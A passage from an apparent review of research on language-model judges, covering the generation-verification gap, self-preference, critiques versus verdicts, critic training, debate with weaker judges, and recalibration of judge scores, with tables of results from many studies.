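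For accept-or-reject verdicts, the gap depends on the two approval rates. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, and the judge has a true approval rate $T$ and a false approval rate $F$, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F} - p$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.6, $T$ is 2/3 and $F$ is 1/2. The gap is positive whenever $T$ is larger than $F$, and halving both rates leaves it unchanged. It therefore depends on how well a judge tells answers apart, regardless of how many it rejects.

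Accurate models have less room to improve, so Song and colleagues also use a *relative gap*. They divide the gap on each question by the share of wrong answers, then average over questions. In the example, the relative gap is 6.7/40, or about 17%.

In older models trained only to predict text, the relative gap on maths problems grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power used in training when the judge reasoned in writing and gave a score from 1 to 10. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and other ways of getting a verdict gave less regular results. The smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers, although they could solve some of the problems.

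Song and colleagues also varied the judge and the answerer separately. The table gives the absolute gap in percentage points for Qwen-2 models on school maths.

| Answers from | Judge: 0.5B | Judge: 1.5B | Judge: 7B | Judge: 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.64 | 2.36 | 5.06 | 21.60 |
| 1.5B | 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 15.14 |
| 7B | −1.35 | 1.55 | 1.97 | 5.30 |
| 72B | −3.09 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.28 |

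Larger judges helped more, but larger answerers benefited less, partly because they had fewer errors left to remove. Their errors were probably also harder to detect, as in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments. Zhou and colleagues found strong evidence of this in later models. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models tend to build a consistent argument on an early mistake, whereas weak models often contradict themselves.

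The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, it was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, as one would expect if checking a fact requires knowing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that this result reflects how well the models already knew these particular facts, not a general lack of a gap on factual questions. On small sudoku puzzles, 8.8% of all the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model's solutions were correct, compared with about 26% of those it accepted. The smaller models gained nothing, even though checking a sudoku is easy in principle, so a judge needs some reasoning ability even for an easy check.

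### Why newer models gain less from checking themselves

Later results suggest that self-evaluation does not become more useful as models improve, even though the relative gap grew in these older models. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models, many with further training in reasoning, on nine benchmarks. Better solvers judged answers more accurately, but they gained no more from judging their own. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers and those of other models in the same family. Their verdicts helped most with answers from other families.

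Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models have already checked their answers before giving them, so another check is less likely to find anything new. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases don't prove that a model checked anything, but the explanation fits the rest of the results.

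Judges also accepted more of an answerer's mistakes when their own solutions more closely resembled the answerer's. A judge that makes the same errors as the answerer will accept those errors as correct.

*TMAS* (2026) reports an extreme example in which a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, scored its own solutions higher on problems it never solved (0.854 on average) than on problems it solved at least once (0.744). On the hardest problems, the model seems to have produced well-structured but wrong solutions and then failed to detect the errors.

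Self-evaluation can still help on difficult work. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to open-ended problems at the frontier of mathematics and then judge each of their own steps. For all three, the share of correct judgements was higher than the share of correct steps. The two shares would be equal for a model that accepted every step, so this suggests that the models could recognise some of their mistakes, at least where most of the steps were right.

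### Small judges with the correct answer

If skill at solving problems helps a judge mainly by giving it an answer to compare against, then small models should judge well when they are given the correct answer. *SLMJury* is a rough test of this, with 16 judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on ten benchmarks. On eight of these, the judge is given the correct answer and decides whether another model's answer is right. On the other two, it gives quality ratings.

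The best judge, Phi-4, gave the right verdict 89.55% of the time across the eight benchmarks. The table shows how accuracy changed with size and with whether the judge replied in one word or reasoned in writing first.

| Judge | Parameters | One-word verdict | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.92% | 76.37% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 84.11% | 85.96% |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 87.56% | 87.81% |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 88.96% | 87.43% |
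| Qwen3 | 14B | 89.51% | 87.93% |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 89.55% | 87.17% |

Size made a big difference among the smallest models but very little above 4 billion parameters. (For debate speeches, which have no correct answer, Sternlicht and colleagues found that models under 7 billion parameters generally did worse.) These accuracies are less impressive than they look because they aren't balanced between right and wrong answers. On one set of school maths problems, the two models whose answers were judged were right 95% and 82% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored about 89%.

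Of the 13 judges tested with both formats, 8 did better on maths when they gave one-word verdicts instead of reasoning first, typically by 2 to 7 points on a benchmark. On general questions, 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, rose from 71% to 95% when it reasoned first. *SLMJury* suggests that comparing two numbers needs less reasoning than working out what a pronoun refers to.

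The two prompts also differed, which may explain part of this. The prompt for one-word verdicts limited the judge to checking the final answer, which was also the benchmark's criterion for correctness. A judge that reasoned through the whole solution might reject a correct answer because of a mistake in an earlier step.

Checking answers against a key was a different skill from rating their quality. Phi-4 ranked first at checking but ninth on MT-Bench, where the standard was the ratings of two much larger models. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.21 with theirs. Phi-4-Reasoning, which has the same base model but more training in reasoning, ranked first on MT-Bench with a correlation of 0.57.

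### When a judge prefers its own answer

Judges often prefer their own answers to those of other models. This *self-preference* is a fault only if the judge's own answer is worse. A strong model should usually prefer its own answers to a weak model's.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two cases. *Legitimate* self-preference is the average probability that the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better, and *illegitimate* self-preference is the same probability when it is worse. If the judge's own answer is better in a share $p$ of comparisons, and the two probabilities are $L$ and $I$, its overall bias is

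$$\text{bias} = (1-p)\,I - p\,(1-L)$$

The first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second is the share in which it wrongly rejects it. The two can cancel out. Suppose a judge's answers are better 80% of the time, and it picks them with probability 0.9 when they are better and 0.4 when they are worse. Its overall bias is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0, even though it picks its own answer in 40% of the cases where that answer is worse.

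But a high $I$ doesn't prove favouritism either. The judge's own answer is usually worse on questions it finds hard, and it is also least able to tell good answers from bad on those questions. It might pick any other plausible wrong answer just as often as its own.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and compared how likely the judge was to prefer each to a better answer. For example, when Qwen2.5-72B had got a maths problem wrong, it preferred its own answer to a better one with an average probability of 54.1%. With another model's wrong answer in its place, the probability was about 34%. Only the difference of about 20 percentage points is evidence of favouritism.

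They applied this to the designs of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, it explained 89.6% of the illegitimate self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. Some models favoured their own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers. GPT-4 did so by about 18 to 23 points on news summaries.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, uses a different control. It compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank the same answer gets from other judges. This cancels out the answer's quality, but not the effect of a false belief behind both the answer and the model's verdict. That effect remains whether or not the model recognises the answer as its own.

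### Do accuracy and size explain the rest?

The self-preference that remains after Roytburg and colleagues' correction tends to be higher in larger models. Each figure in the table is how many percentage points more often a judge preferred its own wrong answer than another model's.

| Judge | General knowledge (MMLU) | Programming (MBPP+) | Maths (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.8 | −0.4 | −1.5 |
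| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.3 | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 6.9 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17.1 | 0.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.3 | 10.3 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −12.6 | −0.3 | −5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 1.0 | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.3 | 6.5 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.3 | 9.0 | −3.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −5.9 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.9 | 8.4 | 1.4 |

Across these eleven models, the rank correlation between size and remaining self-preference is about 0.7 on general knowledge and programming, but 0.35 on maths. Accuracy predicts self-preference at least as well. The number of examples each model got wrong, a rough inverse measure of accuracy, has correlations of about −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7 with self-preference on the three tasks. So models that made fewer mistakes tended to favour their own wrong answers more strongly.

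Of the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 got about half as many general knowledge examples wrong as Llama 3.1 (58 against 109), but its self-preference was 16 points higher. On maths, neither model favoured its own wrong answers. The model family matters too, since the largest Qwen model had a 20-point preference on the same problems. Some of these figures are very uncertain, including the Qwen one, because it rests on only 20 examples.

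Accurate models might show more self-preference because their few mistakes are unusually convincing, rather than because they favour their own work. Mistakes in the replacement answers may also be easier to spot if those answers come from weaker models. Roytburg and colleagues partly tested this by using only replacements from models of similar accuracy and, separately, only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's. The results were similar but less precise. This makes it less likely that convincing mistakes explain all of the self-preference, though one solution can still be more persuasive than another with the same wrong answer.

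Another possibility is that judges favour answers that resemble their own writing and reasoning. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that link self-preference to how predictable the text is to the judge, and others in which judges favour models from their own family or models that behave similarly. If that is the cause, replacing a judge with another model from the same family may not remove the bias.

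## Is writing a good critique the same skill as giving a correct verdict?

The two skills are related, but a judge can have one without the other. Judges often reach the right verdict with a poor critique, and training a model to write useful critiques can leave its verdicts little better. The difference matters most when a person or a weaker model has to act on the judgement, since a bare verdict gives them nothing to check. (Rating critiques that someone else wrote, as judges do in Cooper and colleagues' dataset, is a further task.)

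### Answering, judging and critiquing on one scale

Saunders and colleagues proposed a way to compare these skills in 2022. They measured each one by the quality of the answers it leads to:

- G is the average quality of a model's answers.
- D is the average quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one that its own verdict rates as less likely to be flawed.
- C is the average quality when the model writes a critique of each answer, a person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the less severe flaw wins.

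The gap between discrimination (D) and critique (C) is more relevant here than the gap between discrimination and generation (G), which is close to the generation-verification gap. If a model picks the better of two summaries but can't name a real flaw in the worse one, it scores on D but not on C. A positive D−C gap therefore suggests that the model has knowledge it doesn't put into its critiques.

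One of their measures of quality is how often the chosen answer beats one of the two picked at random. On this measure, G is always 50%. A perfect chooser gets 75%, because half of the time the random pick is the chosen answer itself, which counts as half a win, and otherwise the chosen answer is better.

D and C depend only on how the model orders two answers to the same question, so they are ranking metrics. Saunders and colleagues preferred ranking to verdict accuracy partly because larger models' answers are less often flawed, and accuracy would depend on how well the verdicts were calibrated to each model's answers. The gap between D and C therefore doesn't measure calibration.

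They tested summaries and four artificial tasks in which a program could check both answers and critiques.

| Task | What a valid critique names | Which chose better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | A flaw in the summary | Verdicts |
| Making a logical formula true (3-SAT) | A part of the formula that is still false | Verdicts |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critiques |
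| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Critiques |
| Answering questions about a passage (RACE) | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Critiques |

For summaries, the gap was about the same at every model size. The artificial tasks showed no consistent trend.

### What the human check adds

Using a model's critiques to choose answers can give better results than using its verdicts, partly because of how the two are measured. C relies on a person or program to throw out invalid critiques, while D relies on the model's own verdicts, which are imperfect.

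Suppose one of two sums is wrong and the model can't tell which. Its verdicts pick the correct sum half of the time. The model is then asked to name a wrong digit in each sum, and it names a real error in the wrong sum half of the time. The checker always rejects the critique of the correct sum, because that sum has no wrong digits. If the checker accepts the critique of the wrong sum, the correct sum wins. If it rejects both critiques, the winner is chosen at random. Accuracy is therefore 75% with critiques (C) and 50% with verdicts (D), even though the model couldn't tell which sum was wrong.

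Saunders and colleagues regard this as a real advantage of involving a person. But the person's involvement makes the comparison an unfair test of what the model knows, so they also propose a version of C that replaces the person with the model's own estimate of whether its critique is valid and helpful.

A model's scores sometimes separate accurate critiques from inaccurate ones. One summary misspelled "principles" as "principals". The largest model gave scores of 0.58 to 0.73 to three critiques with the correct spelling, and 0.13 and 0.15 to two that suggested adding a letter. But a spelling mistake is a minor flaw, and the authors suspect that these scores favoured nitpicks over serious objections.

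"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" compares how well a model can judge answers through its critiques (C) with how well it can judge them directly (D). The paper predicted that a model-only version of C would fall below D on the artificial tasks where C had been higher, but didn't test this. On summaries, the model-only version did about as well as the version with a person, though the results were noisy. In another test, the largest model chose between honest summaries and deliberately misleading ones. It chose better with direct verdicts than by scoring its best critique of each summary, however many critiques it wrote.

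The gap can also overstate how often a model detects a flaw but leaves it out of its critique. A model giving a verdict might mark a summary down because the style matches that of a writer whose summaries often have flaws. If it hasn't detected any flaw in the summary itself, it has nothing to put in a critique.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models can respond to errors without writing about them. The researchers inserted mistakes into models' reasoning, and the models sometimes still reached the correct answer without mentioning the mistake or the correction. The researchers also identified a pattern of internal activity that went with this behaviour, and could control how well the models detected errors by changing that pattern.

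### Larger critics and larger answerers

In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) had five sizes of Google's PaLM 2 critique their own and one another's answers. The answers covered school maths, short programs and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. About half of the answers were correct, so guessing would give the right verdict about 50% of the time.

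In one maths problem, a pack of four razors costs $4, the second pack is free, and the buyer has a $2 coupon. The largest model counted the price of both packs and answered 75 cents per razor. Its critique of this answer pointed out that the second pack was free and gave the correct price of 25 cents per razor.

Larger critics were generally good at judging smaller models' answers. When models judged their own answers, larger models did better on maths, but models of every size were close to guessing on TruthfulQA. Luo and colleagues suggest that mistakes in maths are mostly slips, which a second look can catch, while wrong answers on TruthfulQA come from false beliefs that also mislead the critic.

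The choice of questions may have contributed to this. Luo and colleagues favoured questions on which the correct answer and the most common wrong answer came up about equally often, and used that wrong answer as the one to judge. A model that only checks whether an answer matches its own can't do much better than chance on such questions. But they chose the maths questions the same way, and the larger models did find some of their own mistakes on those.

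Luo and colleagues studied critiques but scored only the final verdicts. They assumed that a model that reaches the right verdict has usually analysed the answer correctly. A critic that rejected the 75-cent answer because of an imaginary multiplication error would get full marks.

### Scoring a critique by the correction it leads to

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, tested this assumption by having people rate critiques from a later benchmark that also scores only verdicts.

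| | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Poor critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

In this sample, a correct verdict did not indicate a good critique. Surprisingly, critiques with wrong verdicts were good more often (78%) than those with correct verdicts (68%).

*RealCritic* has a model write a critique and then a corrected solution, and counts the critique as successful if the correction is right. It uses eight sets of maths and multiple-choice questions. When models critique solutions by others, half of the solutions are already correct, so a critic that changed nothing would score 50%.

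| Model | Solving directly | After critiquing its own solution | After critiquing others' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Every model improved on the 50% baseline when it critiqued others' solutions, but only o1-mini, an early reasoning model, improved its own solutions. The other models rarely fixed their own mistakes and more often turned correct solutions into wrong ones.

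Even o1-mini's improvement is doubtful. It came mostly from two of the eight sets, on which o1-mini's first answers were far worse than every other model's. On one set of college maths problems, o1-mini started at 20.1%, while the others started between 40% and 46%. On its second attempt, it may have fixed something other than its reasoning, such as the format of its answers. On the other six sets, critiquing its own solutions lowered its accuracy by about 3 points on average.

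Four of the six models also got fewer correct answers when critiquing others' solutions than when solving the problems from scratch (first column), so they would have done better to ignore the solution they were critiquing. Tang and colleagues tried to stop models from simply solving the problem again, but a correct final answer still depends on solving skill as well as on the critique.

How much a critique improves a text also depends on the model that revises it. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) studied critiques of creative and practical writing in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. When they replaced a small critic with a larger one, a model judge rated the critiques more highly, but the revised texts hardly improved. When they kept the critique and used a larger model to revise the text, the revisions improved substantially. Scoring a critique by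 the revision that follows can therefore underrate a good critique that the reviser couldn't carry out, or overrate a bad one that the reviser ignored.

### Separating the verdict from the repair

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems, and three reviewers each judged all 100 solutions. Whenever a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini revised it using that reviewer's critique, and Tanveer recorded the result.

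| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (itself) | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52 |

Gemini caught more of its own mistakes than gpt-oss-20b did, but it also rejected a third of its correct answers. This did little damage only because Gemini kept 15 of those 18 correct answers despite its mistaken critiques. The three it changed all became wrong.

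These two reviewers differ mostly in strictness. Their balanced accuracy was nearly the same, at 75% for Gemini and 77% for gpt-oss-20b. When Gemini changed a rejected answer, the new one was correct in 9 of 35 cases after its own critiques and in 12 of 24 after critiques from gpt-oss-20b. This suggests that gpt-oss-20b also wrote more useful critiques, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Tanveer counted unreadable reviews as acceptances, and 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable, which made it look more lenient than it was.

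### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that only has to pick the better of two answers can be right half the time by guessing, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that its reasons are sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly preferred the first, but its critique described both answers as factually correct and praised the first one's structure. The human reviewer objected that the second answer contained historical errors.

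When judges' critiques were compared with the main points of human critiques, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's. But on maths problems, models rarely reached the right answer by invalid reasoning, because there are many more possible answers and a lucky guess is unlikely.

In one study, wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, but in Tang and colleagues' sample, most wrong verdicts came with good critiques. "A good critique" probably means something different in each study. A judge that identifies the human reviewer's main objection usually chooses the right answer, but a critique of a maths solution can contain useful advice and still end in the wrong verdict.

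Wang and colleagues used a model to compare the critiques, and it agreed with human labels on 92% of 49 examples. But *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found its automatic scoring method less accurate on explanations written by models than on those written by people.

The order in which a judge writes its critique and verdict also matters. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that giving the verdict first was the most accurate order in five of eight settings. With this order, the critique also agreed with the verdict more often in seven of the eight. That agreement isn't necessarily a good sign, since a model that has already given its verdict may just write a critique that justifies it.

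### Training a critic

Giving correct verdicts and writing good critiques appear to be different skills. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a critic whose feedback a second model, the actor, uses to revise its answers. It found that training the critic on either skill alone doesn't work well for improving both.

A critic rewarded only when the actor's revised answer was correct became too cautious. It encouraged the actor to leave its answers alone, which protected correct answers but fixed few wrong ones. With a larger reward for turning a wrong answer into a correct one, the critic became too aggressive, and the actor changed more of its correct answers to wrong ones. In both cases, the critic's verdicts became more accurate on one kind of answer, correct or wrong, and less accurate on the other.

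Their solution trains the critic in two stages. The first rewards only correct verdicts. The second mainly rewards correct revisions, but keeps a smaller reward for correct verdicts and adds a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. The table shows results for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on competition maths.

| Critic | Correct answers after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
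| None | 36.9% | – |
| Trained on example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Rewarded for revisions only (an earlier method, CTRL) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Both stages, with no verdict reward or penalty in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both stages in full | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The first-stage critic judged answers correctly 9 points more often than the CTRL-trained critic, but its critiques did not lead to more correct answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Critique-RL* (2025), gives an example in which the first-stage critic noticed an error but made such a poor suggestion that the revised answer was also wrong.

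Still, the two skills aren't independent, since the full method did best on both. Xi and colleagues also tested the critics with an outside check that showed which answers were wrong, so that only the quality of the feedback mattered. The fully trained critic's critiques had improved as well as its verdicts, since it led to 53.3% correct answers in this test, compared with 48.4% for the critic trained on example critiques.

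Training on critiques can also improve verdicts. Wang and colleagues gave judges an extra reward when a correct verdict came with a critique that matched the main points of a human one. These judges picked the better answer more often than judges trained on verdicts alone. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a judge to find flaws in mathematical proofs and added a second check on whether the flaws were real, which greatly reduced the number of invented flaws.

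### When a critique helps a weaker judge

Critiques can help people notice flaws they would otherwise miss. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people looked for problems in summaries that others had written to be misleading. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could see eight critiques from a model. About the same share of their objections were valid (73% without help and 71% with it), so the critiques didn't seem to make them much more gullible.

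Model judges don't always benefit. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In one condition, the stronger model defended its answer without a reply. In the other, a second copy of the stronger model also decided whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its view.

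The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often judges that reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

| Stronger model and judge | Gain from critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
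| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that gap alone doesn't explain why critiques helped in only three. In those three, the critic was also clearly better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the other two, it was only about as good as the judge, so its critiques could do little to improve the judge's accuracy.

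The judge must also check what the critic says. *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky and colleagues describes a problem that asks for a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The smallest possible sum is $2n-1$, reached when every other node is attached directly to the root, so that the root's subtree has size $n$ and the other $n-1$ have size 1. The program being judged rejected only values of $s$ below $n$. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it, tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, saw that the smallest possible sum was 5, and rejected the program.

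In one failed case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for $n=0$. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, confidently dismissed the objection, falsely claiming that the program handled $n=0$ separately.

Where critiques helped, they mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. The false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

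Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs and can't tell how much each condition matters, because the two pairs in which the critic had no advantage were also the ones in which judges stopped checking. The successful pairs were also the most capable. A simpler prompt cut the improvement for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 to 7.3 points, so some of the gain depends on the prompt.

In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so a user who trusted the critic could have taken its verdict directly and done about as well. The written critique is more valuable when the user doesn't trust the critic, because it gives the judge a specific claim to check.

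## Can a judge be improved without making the model more capable?

Usually it can. Researchers have improved judges while leaving the model's problem-solving skill unchanged or nearly so. These experiments are the most direct evidence on what limits a judge, because comparisons between models nearly always involve differences in both calibration and capability. If changing only how a model scores answers makes it a better judge, lack of capability wasn't its only limitation.

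### Recalibration with a fitted curve

The simplest change is to adjust the judge's scores without changing the model. A developer collects some answers with known labels, fits a curve that maps the judge's scores to more accurate ones, and applies the curve to new answers.

Two common curves work on the log-odds of a score, $\operatorname{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant $T$, and Platt scaling multiplies them by a constant and adds another:

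$$\text{temperature: } \frac{\operatorname{logit}(s)}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{Platt: } a\,\operatorname{logit}(s) + b$$

With $T = 3$, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.73, 0.05 becomes 0.27, and 0.5 stays the same. Platt scaling can also shift every score up or down. With $a = 1/3$ and $b = -1$, a score of 0.95 becomes about 0.5.

For grades, a developer can instead match the distribution of the judge's grades to that of human grades. If 40% of a judge's grades are 4 or lower and 40% of human grades are 3 or lower, the judge's 4 becomes a 3. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared this method with many others on five sets of human ratings from 1 to 5. Matching the distributions reduced the judges' median absolute error by about 31%, from roughly 0.77 to 0.53. But the median rank correlation with human ratings, pooled over all the methods, was 0.494 both before and after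 recalibration. Most of the methods can't reverse the order of two answers, and those that can didn't improve the order either.

Recalibration also brought cheaper judges closer to expensive ones. Averaged over the methods, it closed 84% of the gap in absolute error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, and 70% of the gap between Qwen3-30B and GPT-5. For three smaller judges, it closed only 35–43% of the gap. A fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, fell further behind, possibly because up to a fifth of its outputs were unreadable.

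A smaller gap in absolute error is weak evidence that most of the medium-sized judges' disadvantage came from how they used the grading scale, though that may be partly true. Giving every answer the median human grade would eliminate the gap between any two judges, but their grades would no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Recalibration also needs a fairly uniform task. On BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own marking criteria, none of the methods achieved an error as low as was typical elsewhere. The same curve has to correct the scores on every question, even though a judge may be too harsh on some and too lenient on others.

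### Using a curve on a new kind of question

Developers often have labels for one kind of question and want to use the judge on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether a curve fitted on one kind still works on another. Thirteen judges stated the probability that each answer was correct, across eight domains that included school maths, programming and summaries. Afrin and Shihab fitted curves in one domain and applied them in another, for 1,176 transfers in total.

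The table covers the main experiment, with eight small judges and 448 transfers. Before recalibration, the average Brier score was 0.414.

| Curve | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
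| Temperature | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Calibrating with sixteen labels from the target domain worked better than reusing a calibration curve fitted on another domain. Temperature scaling probably transfers better than Platt scaling because it can't shift all the scores in one direction. If most answers in the first domain were wrong, Platt scaling can learn to lower every score, which makes calibration worse in a domain where most answers are right.

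After these improvements, the judges score only about as well as a judge that gives every answer 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25. The best method in the table brought the average down to about 0.243, and temperature scaling fitted on one other domain brought it down to 0.267. The judges were very overconfident and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (their average AUROC was 0.61), so most of the gain seems to have come from making their scores less extreme.

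Recalibrating with a curve from another domain is riskier for better judges. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average Brier score of 0.299 before recalibration, and a Platt curve from another domain made the score worse in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, such curves raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt curves fitted on sixteen answers from the new domain lowered it by the same amount and never made it worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only one judge, but the pattern makes sense, since a curve that corrects severe overconfidence in general can do little to improve scores that are already reasonable.

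Afrin and Shihab found that the difference in answer accuracy between the two domains is a poor predictor of when a curve will fail. This difference had a correlation of 0.25 with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling, and only 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

A judge that is calibrated in one domain can be miscalibrated in another, even when the same share of answers is correct in both. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a 0.25 probability of being correct and the other half 0.75. In one domain, 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are correct, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. In another domain, the two shares are reversed. Half of all answers are still correct, but every score is now off by 0.5 from the actual share correct in its group.

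Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain without either labels from that domain or an assumption about how the domains are related. The same unlabelled answers and scores could come from a domain where 25% of the answers are correct or one where 75% are. Whatever probability the method gives, it will be off by at least 0.25 in one of the two.

### Getting finer scores from the same judge

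A fitted curve can't recover differences lost when the judge rounded its score, but a developer can sometimes avoid the rounding. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare successful and failed attempts at Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for models. They tried three changes without any training.

| Change | Pairs in the right order, before | After |
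|---|---|---|
| Average over 20 possible scores instead of taking the most likely one | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Judge 16 times instead of once | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Combine three criteria instead of using one | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

Averaging over the possible scores can break ties and reverse the order of two attempts, which rescaling can't do. With coarse scores, 27% of comparisons were ties.

In one pair, the task was to make a slow database query faster without changing its result. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. The other agent never checked its query on the real database. The judge's written reasoning included this difference, but only in mild terms such as "slightly cleaner". A difference described that mildly can easily be lost when the judge has to give a whole number.

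Kwok and colleagues point out that a finer scale gives the judge no new information about an attempt, so the improvement must come from information the model already had and the coarse score left out. Wang, Zhang and Choi's gains from averaging over digits have the same explanation.

Judging repeatedly helps for a different reason. It averages out random variation between one reading and the next, but it can't correct an error the judge makes every time. Even with these changes, the judge put more than a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order, and fixing some of those errors may well require a more capable model.

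### Pooling judges

A developer can also combine several judges, including weak ones. Suppose half of all answers are correct, one judge is right 80% of the time, another is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The weaker judge should never overrule the stronger one, so adding it doesn't change any verdict. But the stronger judge is right 86% of the time when the two agree and 73% of the time when they disagree. Reporting these probabilities as confidence, instead of a constant 80%, lowers the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.156 and lets the developer check the less certain verdicts first.

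Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues on these grounds against discarding weak judges. If a judge has accuracy $p$ on labelled examples, the ideal weight for its vote is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

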